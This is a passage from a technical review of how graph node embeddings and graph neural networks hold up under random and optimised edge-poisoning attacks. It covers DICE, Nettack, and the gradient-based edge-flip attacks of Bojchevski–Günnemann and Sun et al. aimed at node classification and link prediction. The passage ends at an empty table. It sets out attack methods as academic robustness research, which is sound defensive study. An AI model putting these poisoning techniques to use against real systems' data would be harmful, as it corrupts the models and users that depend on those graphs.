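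### The limit for node2vec

The limit applies to the best possible algorithm, and an embedding might lose the groups much sooner. Kojaku, Radicchi and colleagues (2023), in *Network community detection via neural embeddings*, proved that node2vec can in principle detect groups right up to the limit. They write the condition as

$$\frac{c_{\rm out}}{c}<1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}$$

which is the same as the one above when $c_{\rm in}$ is the larger of the two. In the example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.5.

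Their proof starts from the matrix that Qiu and colleagues derived, whose entries are logarithms of how often two nodes occur together in walks relative to chance. With a long window, a walk can reach the whole graph, so these ratios are close to 1. Since the logarithm of 1 + x is approximately x when x is small, the matrix reduces to a weighted sum of powers of $D^{-1}A$. Its patterns are the solutions of $Au=\lambda Du$, the equation that Bojchevski and Günnemann used for their attack. The pattern with the second-largest eigenvalue separates the two groups, and it receives the most weight in node2vec's matrix. Earlier work had shown that this pattern can be distinguished from those that arise by chance as long as the groups are above the limit.

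The argument assumes a large mean degree, a long window and many dimensions, so Kojaku and colleagues also ran simulations on graphs of 100,000 nodes with mean degrees of 5, 10 and 50. They embedded each graph in 64 dimensions and clustered the vectors with k-means. Even at a mean degree of 5, node2vec did better than chance almost up to the limit, while Laplacian Eigenmaps, an older method, fell well short of it. Reducing node2vec to 16 dimensions made little difference. DeepWalk and LINE have the same limit in theory but did worse in the simulations, which Kojaku and colleagues attribute partly to DeepWalk's tendency to encode degree in its main dimension.

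No method recovered all the groups perfectly at a mean degree of 5, even when few edges ran between groups, because some nodes have more edges to other groups than to their own by chance. In the example with a mean degree of 4, this is true of 2.4% of nodes, and another 6.7% have either the same number of neighbours in each group or no neighbours. Poisoning increases these shares long before it makes the groups undetectable.

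Davison, Morgan and Ward (2023), in *Community Detection Guarantees Using Embeddings Learned by Node2Vec*, prove a stronger kind of result for the same type of random graph, including versions with hubs. They show that k-means on node2vec vectors gives weakly consistent recovery, meaning that the share of misplaced nodes goes to zero as the graph grows. This can't apply to graphs whose mean degree stays at 4, because 1.8% of their nodes have no edges, however large the graph. Such a guarantee is therefore more relevant to graphs like Facebook than to sparse citation graphs.

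Clustering can also fail when the embedding is good. In simulated networks with groups of very different sizes, k-means did poorly on the node2vec vectors, but the results improved greatly when Kojaku and colleagues instead assigned each node to the nearest true group centre. A classifier trained on labelled nodes is closer to this second procedure, because the labels indicate roughly where each group is.

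### How many labels are enough

Zhang and colleagues worked out how the limit changes when an algorithm knows the labels of some nodes. With two groups, the limit disappears once the algorithm knows any fixed share of the labels, and accuracy then changes smoothly with the strength of the groups. With more than four groups, accuracy still jumps suddenly if the share of known labels is small. In their example with five groups and no edges inside any group, the jump disappeared when about 6% of the labels were known.

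The smallest share of labels Mara and colleagues used was 10%, which is above that level. On both Citeseer and Cora, performance was low with 10% of the labels and almost the same with 50% as with 90%.

A neighbour vote would not level off so early as more nodes are labelled. A paper with three neighbours has no labelled neighbour 73% of the time when 10% of nodes have labels, 12.5% at 50%, and 0.1% at 90%. A classifier that uses embeddings needs only enough labelled examples overall to place its boundaries, even if some nodes have no labelled neighbour. For Citeseer, labelling half the papers is apparently enough, but labelling a tenth is not.

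The gap in score between classifiers trained with 10% of the labels and those trained with larger shares was smallest after heavy deletions, larger on the clean graph and largest after heavy additions. Mara and colleagues conclude that predictions from few labels are not robust, and that the problem gets worse as a network becomes denser. Their results support the narrower claim that adding false edges lowers the score of a classifier with few labels more than that of one with many, while deleting edges lowers it less. Deletions may have less effect on the classifier with few labels because its score was already low and because more labels can't help much with nodes that have lost their edges.

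Adding edges also raised density and noise together, because every added edge was false. The experiment therefore shows that few labels and many false edges are a bad combination, but not that few labels are a particular problem in a naturally dense graph. Running it on PolBlogs would test the second claim.

### DICE on a graph with no same-label edges

DICE assumes homophily, and Mara and colleagues tested what happens without it, using node2vec on two small graphs. The internet industry partnership network (IIP) has 219 companies, each labeled with one of three lines of business, and 630 partnerships. Its homophily is fairly strong, with 70.9% of edges joining companies in the same line of business. StudentDB, a snapshot of a University of Antwerp database, has 395 nodes, such as students, professors, courses and rooms. Each node's label is its type, and the edges record relations such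 as a student taking a course, so no edge joins two nodes of the same type.

When the DICE attack budget increased from 20% to 60%, the share of misclassified nodes rose on the IIP graph but fell on the StudentDB graph.

The result for IIP is what the two-group example suggests. At a budget of 60%, DICE lowers the share of same-label edges from 70.9% to 40.9%. If three equally common labels were unrelated to the edges, the share would be 33%, so little of the original pattern remains.

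On StudentDB, DICE has no same-label edges to delete, so it can only add edges between nodes of different types. These additions fit the existing pattern, in which nodes of the same type are never connected. Added edges also strengthen the pattern in a two-group graph with a mean degree of 4 and no edges inside either group. There, a node's lead (its same-group neighbours minus its other-group neighbours) averages −4, with a standard deviation of 2. Adding 20% more edges between the groups changes the average to −4.8 but raises the standard deviation only to 2.2, so the groups become easier to detect.

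Mara and colleagues similarly argue that the new edges strengthen the heterophilic pattern, weaken the local structure and make nodes of the same type more similar. A method like node2vec can benefit because it uses information from beyond the direct neighbours.

The weakening of local structure may matter more. The only regularity in the new edges is that they join nodes of different types, and with seven labels this gives little information about any one node. For graphs with only this regularity and k equal groups, Zhang and colleagues report that efficient algorithms start to work without labels at a mean degree of $(k-1)^2$, which is 36 for seven groups. StudentDB has a mean degree of 17.3, which would rise to 27.7 if the attacker used the whole 60% budget on additions. The original database also has much stronger rules, such as rooms being connected only to courses, and random additions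 between types break them.

The added edges can connect distant parts of the university. On the clean graph, node2vec would tend to put students near their own courses and far from students in other programmes, which does not help distinguish students from courses. Random links between programmes would reduce these differences. Mara and colleagues did not test this directly. One test would be to add edges between programmes without regard to type, which should also help classification if this explanation is right.

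### When heterophily protects a node

Zhu and colleagues studied the same question mathematically for a two-layer graph neural network without non-linear steps, with an attacker who adds or deletes one edge after training. On a homophilic graph, a change can increase the target node's loss only if it reduces homophily, either by deleting an edge between nodes with the same label or by adding one between nodes with different labels. Some changes that reduce homophily do not increase the loss.

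On a heterophilic graph, the effect of changing an edge depends on the degrees of both the target and the node at the other end. If either degree is low, reducing homophily still harms classification. If both are high enough, only changes that increase homophily are harmful. This is because the neural network passes on an average over each node and its neighbours. When the other node has only one or two edges, that average mostly reflects its own features, which point to the wrong label if its label differs from the target's. When it has many neighbours with other labels, the average no longer resembles its own label.

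The theorem's condition is exact, so it can be applied to a typical node in StudentDB, which has 17 neighbours, none of its own type, in a network with seven labels. For such a node, the effect of adding an edge to a node of another type reverses when that other node has 10 or more edges. A random node of typical degree has more than that, so the added edge should not hurt classification. This agrees with the experiment, although the theorem concerns a network with node features and a change made after training, and the experiment had neither.

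An attacker who chooses carefully which nodes to connect can avoid this protection. Zhu and colleagues used Nettack, an optimised attack, to make one change per target on five graphs. Every successful change on the three homophilic graphs reduced homophily, and almost all of them added an edge. On the two graphs with little or no homophily, the attack always connected the target to a node for which the model predicted a different label. Nearly all of these nodes had one or two edges, and none had more than five. Heterophily may therefore protect a graph from DICE, which ignores degree, but not from an attack that looks for low-degree nodes.

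### What node features change

The analysis also suggests a defence based on giving more weight to a node's own features. A graph convolutional network gives them about the same weight as those of each neighbour. Zhu and colleagues proved that, on a homophilic graph, increasing their weight reduces the harm from a damaging edge. In their experiments, the attack from Zügner and Günnemann's paper on meta learning changed 20% of Cora's edges before training. The accuracy of a graph convolutional network fell from 83.1% to 32.0%, while that of GraphSAGE, which handles a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours, fell from 82.2% to 54.7%.

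A small drop can also mean that the classifier got little from the graph before the attack. On a strongly heterophilic patent graph with five labels, the same attack lowered the accuracy of a graph attention network (which learns how much weight to give each neighbour) only from 27.3% to 25.0%. Its accuracy before the attack was not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common labels.

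Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning*, found the same pattern with random edits. They trained models on the clean Citeseer graph and on Cornell, a heterophilic graph of web pages, and changed the edges only at test time:

| Model and graph | Clean | 50% of edges added | 50% of edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network, Citeseer | 0.589 | 0.484 | 0.570 |
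| Graph attention network, Citeseer | 0.608 | 0.474 | 0.595 |
| Their own model, Citeseer | 0.678 | 0.573 | 0.650 |
| Graph convolutional network, Cornell | 0.289 | 0.286 | 0.300 |
| Graph attention network, Cornell | 0.248 | 0.237 | 0.229 |
| Their own model, Cornell | 0.541 | 0.451 | 0.467 |

The two standard models appear perfectly robust on Cornell only because they did so badly on the clean graph. The model that Yan and colleagues designed for both kinds of graph did much better on the clean graph and lost 7 to 9 points when it was poisoned. Small differences in the table mean little, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.158 for the graph convolutional network on the clean Citeseer graph and 0.122 on Cornell.

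On Citeseer, increasing the number of edges by half did far more harm than removing half of them. In Mara and colleagues' experiment, deletions did more harm at budgets this large. Node features are a likely reason for the difference, since the methods in that experiment did not use them. A model can still use a paper's words after the paper loses its edges, but false edges mix in the words of unrelated papers. The timing of the edits may also matter, because a model already trained on a clean graph needs fewer edges at test time than one trained on the damaged graph.

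Whether adding or deleting edges does more harm varies even among models that use features. *DHG-Bench* (2025) tested neural networks for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. Random changes to the structure did little harm to most of the models on the datasets Cora and Actor. On Actor, however, removing edges greatly reduced SheafHyperGNN's performance, while adding edges reduced it very little.

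Homophily lets a defender clean a graph simply by removing the edges that seem to join nodes with different labels. *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) presents a method that predicts which edges of the test graph are homophilic, then filters and reweights them. In the hardest test, the experimenters replaced a quarter of the edges with random ones. A graph convolutional network still did better on the filtered version of this damaged graph than on the original, undamaged test graph.

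The effect of filtering out edges between nodes with different labels depends on how the labels relate to the edges. *Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Graphs with Heterophily* (2026) identifies separating harmful noise from informative different-label edges as a key difficulty for defences on heterophilic graphs. In StudentDB, every edge joins nodes with different labels, so a perfect filter of this kind would delete all the edges.

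## What reconstruction and link prediction need from the graph

Node classification depends on which group a node belongs to, while reconstruction and link prediction depend on which pairs of nodes are closest, even within a group. In a group of 50 chess players, for example, each might know about 15 of the others. A classifier can label all 50 correctly as long as the embedding keeps the group together. Recovering who knows whom requires an embedding that puts each player closer to those 15 than to the other 34.

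Only the relative distances between node vectors matter here. *Evaluating Node Embeddings of Complex Networks* (2021) scores each pair of nodes as 1 − d/d_max, where d is the distance between their vectors and d_max is the largest distance, so doubling every distance would leave the scores unchanged.

### Several paths between the same two nodes

The rest of the graph usually contains evidence of a deleted edge. If someone deletes the edge between a and b in the six-person example, c is the only friend either has left. Their rows in the adjacency matrix are then identical, so most methods would give them nearly the same vector, which suggests an edge. The pair (a, d) also has c in common, but d has two other friends, so the resemblance is weaker. But deleting the edge between c and d leaves two separate triangles. All nine pairs of a chess player and a rower then look alike, and a method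 could only guess which pair used to be connected.

The simplest such trace is a common neighbour, which gives two nodes a path of two steps. If an attacker deletes a share b of the edges at random, each edge survives with probability 1 − b and each two-step path with probability (1 − b)². Paths through different common neighbours have no edges in common, so a pair with m common neighbours loses all of them with probability

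$$\big(1-(1-b)^2\big)^m$$

At b = 0.2, each path survives with probability 0.64. The table gives the probability of losing every path:

| Common neighbours | 20% of edges deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.003 | 0.82 |

Deletions can also change the ranking of pairs that keep some of their paths. If a scorer counts common neighbours, a connected pair with two always outranks an unconnected pair with one on the clean graph. After 20% deletions, it does so only 75% of the time, counting ties as half. A connected pair with five common neighbours still outranks the unconnected pair 98% of the time.

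### Edges already seen and edges to infer

In reconstruction, only the deleted edges depend on this indirect evidence. In link prediction, every tested edge does, because the experimenter has withheld it.

Withholding test edges also removes paths, just as a random deletion attack does. Suppose an experimenter withholds 20% of the edges, as Menand and Seshadhri did, and an attacker then deletes 20% of the rest. Each two-step path survives both with probability 0.64², or 0.41. The next table gives the probability that a tested edge is missing from the embedded graph and has no two-step path left either:

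| Task | One common neighbour | Five common neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, clean graph | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction, 20% deleted | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Link prediction, clean graph | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| Link prediction, 20% deleted | 0.59 | 0.07 |

For pairs of nodes with one common neighbour, link prediction is worse off before the attack than reconstruction is after it. For pairs with five common neighbours, withholding edges does little harm by itself, but the attack makes losing all the evidence about twelve times as likely.

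### Sparse graphs, clustered graphs and hubs

The number of common neighbours a typical edge has depends on the graph's density and on its clustering, the probability C that two neighbours of the same node are connected. If two connected nodes each have d neighbours, they share about (d − 1)C of them. With 44 neighbours and a C of 0.5, that is more than 20. With 3.5 neighbours and a C of 0.25, it is about 0.6, so many edges have no common neighbour. Random deletions should therefore do little harm to link prediction in a dense, clustered social network but a lot in a sparse citation graph.

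Density doesn't help link prediction unless the graph is also clustered. In a random graph with as many nodes and edges as the Facebook graph, two people would share about 0.5 friends on average, whether or not they knew each other. Deletions couldn't harm link prediction there because the graph would have no pattern from which to predict links.

A shop's graph of users and items has no triangles, so its redundancy comes from longer paths. The shortest indirect path from a user to an item has three edges and has only a 51% chance of surviving when 20% of edges are deleted. Three-edge paths are also useful for protein interactions. *Why Weighting Matters* (Shi and Meyer, 2026) mentions an earlier method that scores protein pairs by these paths, giving less weight to paths through high-degree proteins.

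Shi and Meyer explain why shared hubs should count for less. In their model, each node has a position on a disk with hyperbolic geometry. Its distance from the centre represents its popularity, and its angle represents the kind of node it is. Two nodes are connected if they are close enough. A node's distance from the centre can be inferred from its degree, so only the difference in angle between two nodes remains to be estimated. Their common neighbours of each degree k provide a separate, noisy estimate of that difference. A hub near the centre connects to nodes at almost any angle, so two nodes sharing a hub is weak evidence that their angles are similar.

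The weights that minimise the variance of the combined estimate approach 1/k for large k. This limit matches resource allocation, an existing measure that sums 1/k over the common neighbours. The derivation treats the counts of common neighbours as independent, which is only approximately true in a large graph.

With these weights, five common neighbours may count for little more than one. Suppose two people share five friends, of whom one has 10 friends and the other four are celebrities with 1,000 each. The first friend contributes 0.1 to the pair's score and the celebrities contribute 0.004 in total. Deleting either of the two edges that connect the first friend to the pair removes 96% of the score. If 20% of edges are deleted at random, this happens with probability 0.36.

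Shi and Meyer show that, if one ignores the angle, the product of two nodes' degrees gives a rough estimate of their closeness, even when the pair has lost all its common neighbours. Random deletions barely affect this estimate for high-degree nodes, since a node with 100 neighbours keeps about 80 of them after 20% of edges are deleted. Degree bias can therefore hide damage from deletions as well as from additions.

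### What false edges do to the evidence

Adding edges at random keeps all the true paths and creates false ones, spread thinly over a very large number of pairs. On Citeseer, adding 20% more edges creates about 5,600 new two-step paths among 2.2 million unconnected pairs, so roughly one pair in 400 gains a false common neighbour. On Facebook, adding the same percentage creates 1.7 million new paths, or about 0.2 per pair, which hardly matters for friends who have 20 other friends in common.

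Random additions should therefore lower AUC less than deletions do for a scorer that counts common neighbours. Average precision could fall more on Citeseer, where the pairs with a false common neighbour outnumber the 3,668 true edges.

Methods that use long walks are more exposed to false edges. If the attack adds 20% more edges, one step in six follows a false edge on average, so a ten-step walk stays on true edges only about 16% of the time. Deletions never send a walk along a false edge. But a walk that has followed a false edge can end up almost anywhere, so no single false pair of nodes co-occurs very often. How much this noise matters depends on what information the embedding keeps.

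### Rebuilding a graph from its embedding

An embedding may discard the paths that would have made a missing edge predictable. To find out what information an embedding keeps, Chanpuriya, Musco and colleagues (2021), in *DeepWalking Backwards*, ran NetMF in reverse. They started from a matrix that gave every possible edge the same probability, computed the NetMF matrix of that uncertain graph, and compared it with the low-dimensional version stored in the real graph's embedding. They then adjusted the probabilities to reduce the difference, repeating this for up to 500 rounds. Besides the embedding, they assumed only the number of edges.

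On six real graphs, including Cora and Citeseer, the rebuilt graph had nearly the same embedding as the original at every dimension they tried, but not the same edges. With few dimensions, the relative error of its adjacency matrix was often close to 1. For two graphs with equally many edges, of which they share a fraction s, this error equals

$$\sqrt{2(1-s)}$$

An error of 1 therefore means that about half of the edges were correct. The number of triangles could also be far from the original, while the average path length stayed close to it.

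Reconstruction preserved communities much better. Chanpuriya and colleagues measured each community's conductance, roughly the share of its members' connections that lead outside it. With 128 dimensions or more, the largest communities had almost the same conductance in the original and rebuilt graphs. In some cases it was lower in the rebuilt graph, making the community look more distinct than it really is.

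They then embedded the rebuilt graph and trained a classifier on the new vectors. The classifier did almost as well as one trained on the original embedding when they kept the edges as probabilities, but it did worse when they first drew a definite set of edges from those probabilities.

A graph can differ from the original in many edges and still support nearly the same classification if the changes preserve the communities, but the same changes would ruin a reconstruction. Mara and colleagues found the reverse with their attacks, which often added edges between communities.

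The loss of detail also fits the earlier suggestion that NetMF withstood random additions on Facebook because it keeps only the strongest patterns.

### The dispute over triangles

If two connected nodes have a common neighbour, the three form a triangle, so an embedding that loses triangles loses the evidence from common neighbours. In *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks*, Seshadhri, Stolman and colleagues (2020) argued that low-dimensional embeddings cannot preserve many triangles while keeping degrees low. They studied embeddings in which the probability of an edge is the dot product of the two nodes' vectors, clipped to between 0 and 1. Producing many triangles requires vectors long enough to have large dot products. Most pairs of these long vectors must also be nearly perpendicular to keep degrees low, and a space with few dimensions has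 room for only a few such directions.

They prove that the number of dimensions must grow almost in proportion to the number of nodes n. For vectors of equal length, the bound is

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{c\,(\Delta^2+c^4)}\,n$$

where Δ is the number of triangles among nodes of degree at most c, divided by n. For a graph the size of Facebook with Δ = 1 and c = 10, this comes to only 0.04 dimensions, so the theorem doesn't rule out any practical embedding there.

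The experiments are more persuasive. Seshadhri and colleagues embedded a physics co-authorship graph in 100 dimensions and generated random graphs from the embedding. These graphs had about the right degrees and total number of triangles, but triangles among low-degree nodes were 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in the real graph. Embeddings from node2vec also produced too few of these triangles, even when edges were scored by logistic regression on the elementwise product of the two nodes' embeddings, the method that Mara and colleagues use. On a Facebook graph with only 4,039 nodes, a factorisation with 2,000 dimensions still did not reproduce the number of low-degree triangles.

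Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues (2020), in *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks*, replied that the problem comes from giving each node a single vector. With two vectors per node, three dimensions are enough for a graph consisting of separate, fully connected groups, which has as many triangles as its degrees allow. All members of a group are placed at the same point x on a line, with different groups more than 2 apart. Each node's first vector is (2 − x², 1, 2x) and its second is (1, −x², x). The dot product of one node's first vector with another node's second is 2 minus the squared distance between their points, which gives 2 within a group and less than −2 between groups. Raising values below 0 to 0 and lowering values above 1 to 1 gives exactly the right edges.

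They also found exact embeddings of real graphs by fitting the two sets of vectors directly to the edges:

| Graph | Dimensions for an exact fit | Random graph with similar degrees | Random graph with as many edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 32 | 96 | 80 |
| Citeseer | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Cora | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Facebook needs far fewer dimensions than a random graph with similar degrees, so its embedding must exploit some real structure. For the citation graphs, the test is too coarse to tell, because the search used multiples of 16. (An attempt at 8 dimensions failed on the real graphs.)

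A 16-dimensional embedding can store a random graph with as many edges as Cora, even though none of those edges is predictable from the others, so it could also store every false edge an attacker adds. On Cora, the embedding has about 87,000 numbers for some 5,300 edges, or about 16 per edge. Chanpuriya and colleagues warn that an exact fit may be overfitting, and report that their embeddings classified nodes poorly in initial tests.

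Three members of the first team returned to the subject in *Classic Graph Structural Features Outperform Factorization-Based Graph Embedding Methods on Community Labeling* (Stolman, Levy and colleagues, 2022), a study of whether embeddings can be used to determine if two nodes belong to the same community. For methods that approximate a similarity matrix directly by dot products, they proved that if each node's scores add up to at most 1 in absolute value, an embedding with d dimensions can give at most d/(2ε²) pairs a score of at least ε. Suppose 100,000 nodes form groups of 20, making 950,000 pairs within groups. Splitting each node's total score of 1 evenly across its group would give each pair a score of 0.05, but an embedding with 128 dimensions can give at most 25,600 pairs a score that high.

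DeepWalk and node2vec avoid this limit because they pass the dot products through an exponential function. Stolman and colleagues show that such methods can represent small communities with a number of dimensions that grows only logarithmically with n. But they also prove that multiplying each vector by a random factor close to 1 destroys nearly all of this structure when n is large. This is plausible because, with the exponential function, raising a dot product by 10%, from 11.5 to 12.65, more than triples the corresponding weight. They take this sensitivity as strong evidence that training is unlikely to find the right vectors.

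The theorem proves this instability only for noise in the vectors, so it does not show that a few false edges would have the same effect.

In their experiments, a logistic regression model with four features computed from the graph did better than all the embeddings, so the graph still contained evidence that the embeddings had lost. Two of the features measured how often a random walk with restarts from one node visits the other, one compared the two nodes' neighbourhoods, and one measured how easily cutting edges could separate them.

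Community size seems to matter a great deal. In *Convergence Guarantees for the DeepWalk Embedding on Block Models* (2024), DeepWalk completely separated three groups of 200 nodes even with a single dimension. Stolman and colleagues got poor results on artificial graphs, including one with 100,000 nodes in groups of 20. An embedding can therefore preserve a few large groups, which is often enough for classification, while losing the small, tightly connected groups that make individual links predictable.

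### Link predictors under random noise

There is little direct evidence on how random noise affects link prediction. Wan and colleagues removed random edges, but only to compare performance measures. Mara and colleagues' reconstruction experiment is a partial test, and only of deletions.

A calculation can partly fill the gap. Menand and Seshadhri's artificial graph has 200 groups of 50 nodes, in which any two members of a group have a 30% chance of an edge. Suppose an experimenter withholds 20% of the edges, an attacker changes the rest at random, and a scorer counts common neighbours. Ignoring the rare edges between groups, the results are:

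| Change to the training graph | Withheld edges with no common neighbour | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0.97 |
| 20% of edges added | 6% | 0.97 |
| 20% of edges deleted | 16% | 0.92 |
| 50% of edges deleted | 50% | 0.75 |

An embedding might do much better than this after deletions. Even when half the training edges are gone, each node still has about six neighbours in its group, so longer paths connect almost all the members. A method that detects the groups can rank pairs within a group above pairs from different groups and keep a high AUC. But it would be using the same group structure as a classifier, and it couldn't identify which members of a group know each other.

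Something similar probably happened on Facebook. After 90% of the edges are deleted, even a pair with 20 common friends has an 82% chance of losing all of them. Methods that still had a high AUC at such budgets must have relied on longer paths, groups or degrees.

### Proximity signals on a transaction graph

In *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning*, Heidrich, Heidemann and colleagues (2026) seem to have found that information about closeness does not survive moderate deletions, although it should if two nodes usually have several paths between them. They tried to identify illicit transactions in a Bitcoin graph from each transaction's features, then added information from the graph. Their proximity signals were DeepWalk and three versions of node2vec, and their community signals were the groups found by three community-detection algorithms.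 They removed 25% or 50% of the edges at random and recomputed the signals each time.

The first two columns of results below give the average gain in F1 over a model without graph information. The last two leave out one of the five classifiers, a support vector classifier (SVC):

| Edges removed | Proximity | Community | Proximity, without SVC | Community, without SVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.062 | +0.049 | +0.022 | +0.010 |
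| 25% | +0.036 | +0.037 | +0.004 | +0.003 |
| 50% | −0.025 | +0.031 | −0.008 | 0.000 |

Proximity signals lose value faster either way, but the SVC accounts for nearly three quarters of their decline and for the entire gain from community signals after 50% removal. Without graph information, its F1 was only 0.648, compared with at least 0.828 for the other four classifiers, and varied a lot between runs. Adding almost any features to the SVC improved its F1 on the full graph, so part of the apparent gain may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

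The negative values for proximity probably arose because Heidrich and colleagues tuned each classifier on the full graph and kept those settings after removing edges. A classifier that had learned to rely on good embeddings then received bad ones. With new settings, it might have learned to ignore them and performed about as well as without the graph. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, still gained slightly from proximity signals after 50% of edges were removed (0.928 against 0.920).

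The graph's sparsity also limits how far the result transfers. The graph has 203,769 transactions and 234,355 edges, a mean degree of 2.3, so it has little redundancy. Removing a quarter of the edges must split it into at least 28,000 pieces. Removing half must leave at least 86,000, with an average of at most 2.4 transactions each. No embedding can recover how close two transactions are if they are in different pieces. The rapid loss of proximity information is therefore what the path argument predicts for a very sparse graph, and is little evidence of what would happen in a clustered one like Facebook.

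Heidrich and colleagues also tested node classification rather than link prediction, and they added no false edges. They measured how useful proximity vectors are for finding fraud, and the same vectors may be more or less useful for ranking pairs of nodes.

Information about groups may still outlast information about pairs, because a neighbour can indicate a node's group if the edge between them survives, while a common neighbour is evidence for a link only if its edges to both nodes survive. If half the edges are deleted at random, a node with three neighbours has a 12.5% chance of losing all of them, but a pair with three common neighbours has a 42% chance. In a sparse graph with strong groups, random deletions could therefore harm link prediction more than node classification.

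## Attacks aimed at classification and attacks aimed at links

An attacker who knows the task the embeddings will be used for can choose which edges to flip by their effect on that task instead of on the embedding's overall loss. Bojchevski and Günnemann designed one attack for node classification and one for link prediction, and both use the same estimate of the embeddings after a flip.

### Predicting where a vector will move

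The general attack needed only the eigenvalues of Au = λDu, because these determine the loss. A classifier or link scorer uses the node vectors themselves, so a targeted attack also has to predict how the patterns u change. To do this, Bojchevski and Günnemann use a simplified embedding. Each coordinate of a node's vector is the node's value in one pattern, multiplied by λ + λ² + … + λᵀ, where T is the window size. The simplified vectors did about as well on tasks as the usual ones. Bojchevski and Günnemann use them only to choose which edges to change, and measure the damage on ordinary DeepWalk embeddings trained on the poisoned graph.

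A flip changes the adjacency matrix by ΔA and the degrees by ΔD. The standard first-order approximation for the change in a pattern is

$$\Delta u\approx-(A-\lambda D)^{+}\,(\Delta A-\lambda\,\Delta D-\Delta\lambda\,D)\,u$$

where the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that has none. The pseudo-inverse is the expensive part, but it doesn't depend on the flip, so the attacker computes it once per pattern. The whole calculation took a few minutes, compared with a few seconds for the eigenvalues alone.

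In the six-person graph, the pattern that separates the two triangles gives a and b the value 0.315. If the attacker adds the edge (a, e), the formula predicts that a's value will fall to 0.191 and b's will rise to 0.409. The exact values are 0.204 and 0.354, so the estimate is fairly good for a, the node under attack, and worse for b.

### Misclassifying one node

To attack classification, the attacker first trains logistic regression on the clean embeddings. For each possible flip at the target node, the attacker estimates the target's new vector and computes its margin, which is the score of the true label minus the highest score among the other labels. The attacker makes the flips that leave the smallest margins, up to the budget. Bojchevski and Günnemann averaged the margins over ten classifiers. They considered only flips at the target because flips elsewhere did much less damage in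 early tests.

The experiment targeted every node of Cora in turn and allowed three more flips than the node had edges. On average, the optimised attack caused 77.89% of nodes to be misclassified, compared with 33.64% for random flips. Nodes with few edges were the easiest to misclassify. The baselines never succeeded on high-degree nodes, but the optimised attack worked on some of them.

The attacks do not cause all of these errors, because DeepWalk also makes mistakes on clean graphs (about 20% on the citation graph Cora-ML in Zügner and Günnemann's experiments).

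The budget of d + 3 flips for a node with d neighbours is also generous. Bojchevski and Günnemann chose it so that degrees would not change noticeably, but a paper with 40 neighbours gets 43 flips, enough to more than double its degree. If a node took the majority label of its neighbours, d + 1 changes would always be enough to outnumber the original d neighbours, so this budget could change any node's label.

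The same vote shows why random flips fail on high-degree nodes despite the large budget. Suppose all 40 neighbours share the paper's label. Almost all random flips at this paper would add neighbours, since it has nearly 2,800 non-neighbours. With seven equally common labels, each label would get about six of the 43 new neighbours, and the true label would still win by about 46 votes to 6 for each other label. An attacker who instead links the paper to 43 papers with the same wrong label would win by 43 to 40.

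### Lowering the scores of a set of links

For link prediction, Bojchevski and Günnemann drew a target set of 10% of Cora's edges and three times as many non-edges. They included more non-edges because a real attacker often cares more about creating a link, such as a recommendation, than about hiding one. The attacker may flip only node pairs outside the target set.

The attack starts from an embedding of the graph without the target edges. For each candidate flip, the attacker estimates all the vectors that would result, scores the target pairs by dot product and computes the average precision. The attacker then poisons the graph with the flips that give the lowest average precision.

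When the attacker flipped about 12.5% of the edges, link prediction performance fell by almost 10%. The attack did much better than the baselines, and removing edges worked better than adding them.

### Why the two results don't rank the tasks

The 78% misclassification rate for nodes comes from thousands of separate attacks, each on one node of an otherwise clean graph, while the 10% loss for links comes from a single attack on thousands of pairs at once. The gap between these figures therefore doesn't by itself show that classification is more fragile.

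On Cora, the classification attack has an average budget of 8.7 flips per target node. The link attack has about 1,000 flips for about 3,200 target pairs, or 0.3 per pair, so the classification attack has nearly 30 times as many flips per target. Attacking all 2,810 nodes at once with their full budgets would take about 24,400 flips. Even if every flip served two targets, the total would be 12,200, one and a half times the number of edges in the graph.

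The attackers in classification could also edit the target's own edges, where edits do the most damage, whereas those in link prediction could not edit the target pairs. Finally, a node counts as misclassified if its margin drops even slightly below zero, but average precision falls far only if many non-edges come to rank above many edges.

### Attacks on one link and on a whole test set

In *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) studied two attacks on link prediction. The integrity attack tries to raise or lower the score of one pair of nodes, while the availability attack tries to lower the average precision over a whole test set. They attacked DeepWalk and LINE, both of which implicitly factorise a known matrix Z into node vectors X and a second set of vectors Y.

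Instead of estimating whole flips, the attack treats the adjacency matrix as a table of weights between 0 and 1 and repeatedly adjusts them:

$$A^{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(A^{t}-s_t\,\nabla_A L\big)$$

Here s is the step size, and Proj moves any weight outside the range to the nearest limit. For an availability attack, L is the total score of the tested edges minus the total score of the tested non-edges. For an integrity attack, L is the score of the target pair, negated if the attacker wants to raise that score.

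To find the gradient, Sun and colleagues trace the effect of an edge weight on the entries of Z, then on the node vectors, and finally on the scores. The middle step uses the fact that, once training has finished, each node's vector is the best least-squares fit to its row of Z. This gives

$$\frac{\partial X_i}{\partial Z_{ij}}=\Big(\sum_{j'\in\Omega_i}Y_{j'}Y_{j'}^{\top}\Big)^{-1}Y_j$$

where Ω lists the non-zero entries of row i. The derivation treats Y, the degrees and the total degree as fixed. Absent edges start with a small weight such as 0.001, because the gradient would otherwise ignore them. After the last step, the attacker adds the absent edges whose weights are closest to 1, or deletes the existing edges whose weights are closest to 0.

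For the availability attack, Sun and colleagues withheld 15% of the edges, matched them with as many non-edges, and used two thirds of these pairs as the test set, which the attacker could not edit. The table gives the average precision after 300 changes, which is about 8% of the edges in Citeseer and 5.5% of those in the usual version of Cora. (They list 2,708 edges for Cora, the same as the number of nodes, which is probably a misprint.)

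| Graph and method | Clean | Random additions | Chosen additions | Random deletions | Chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
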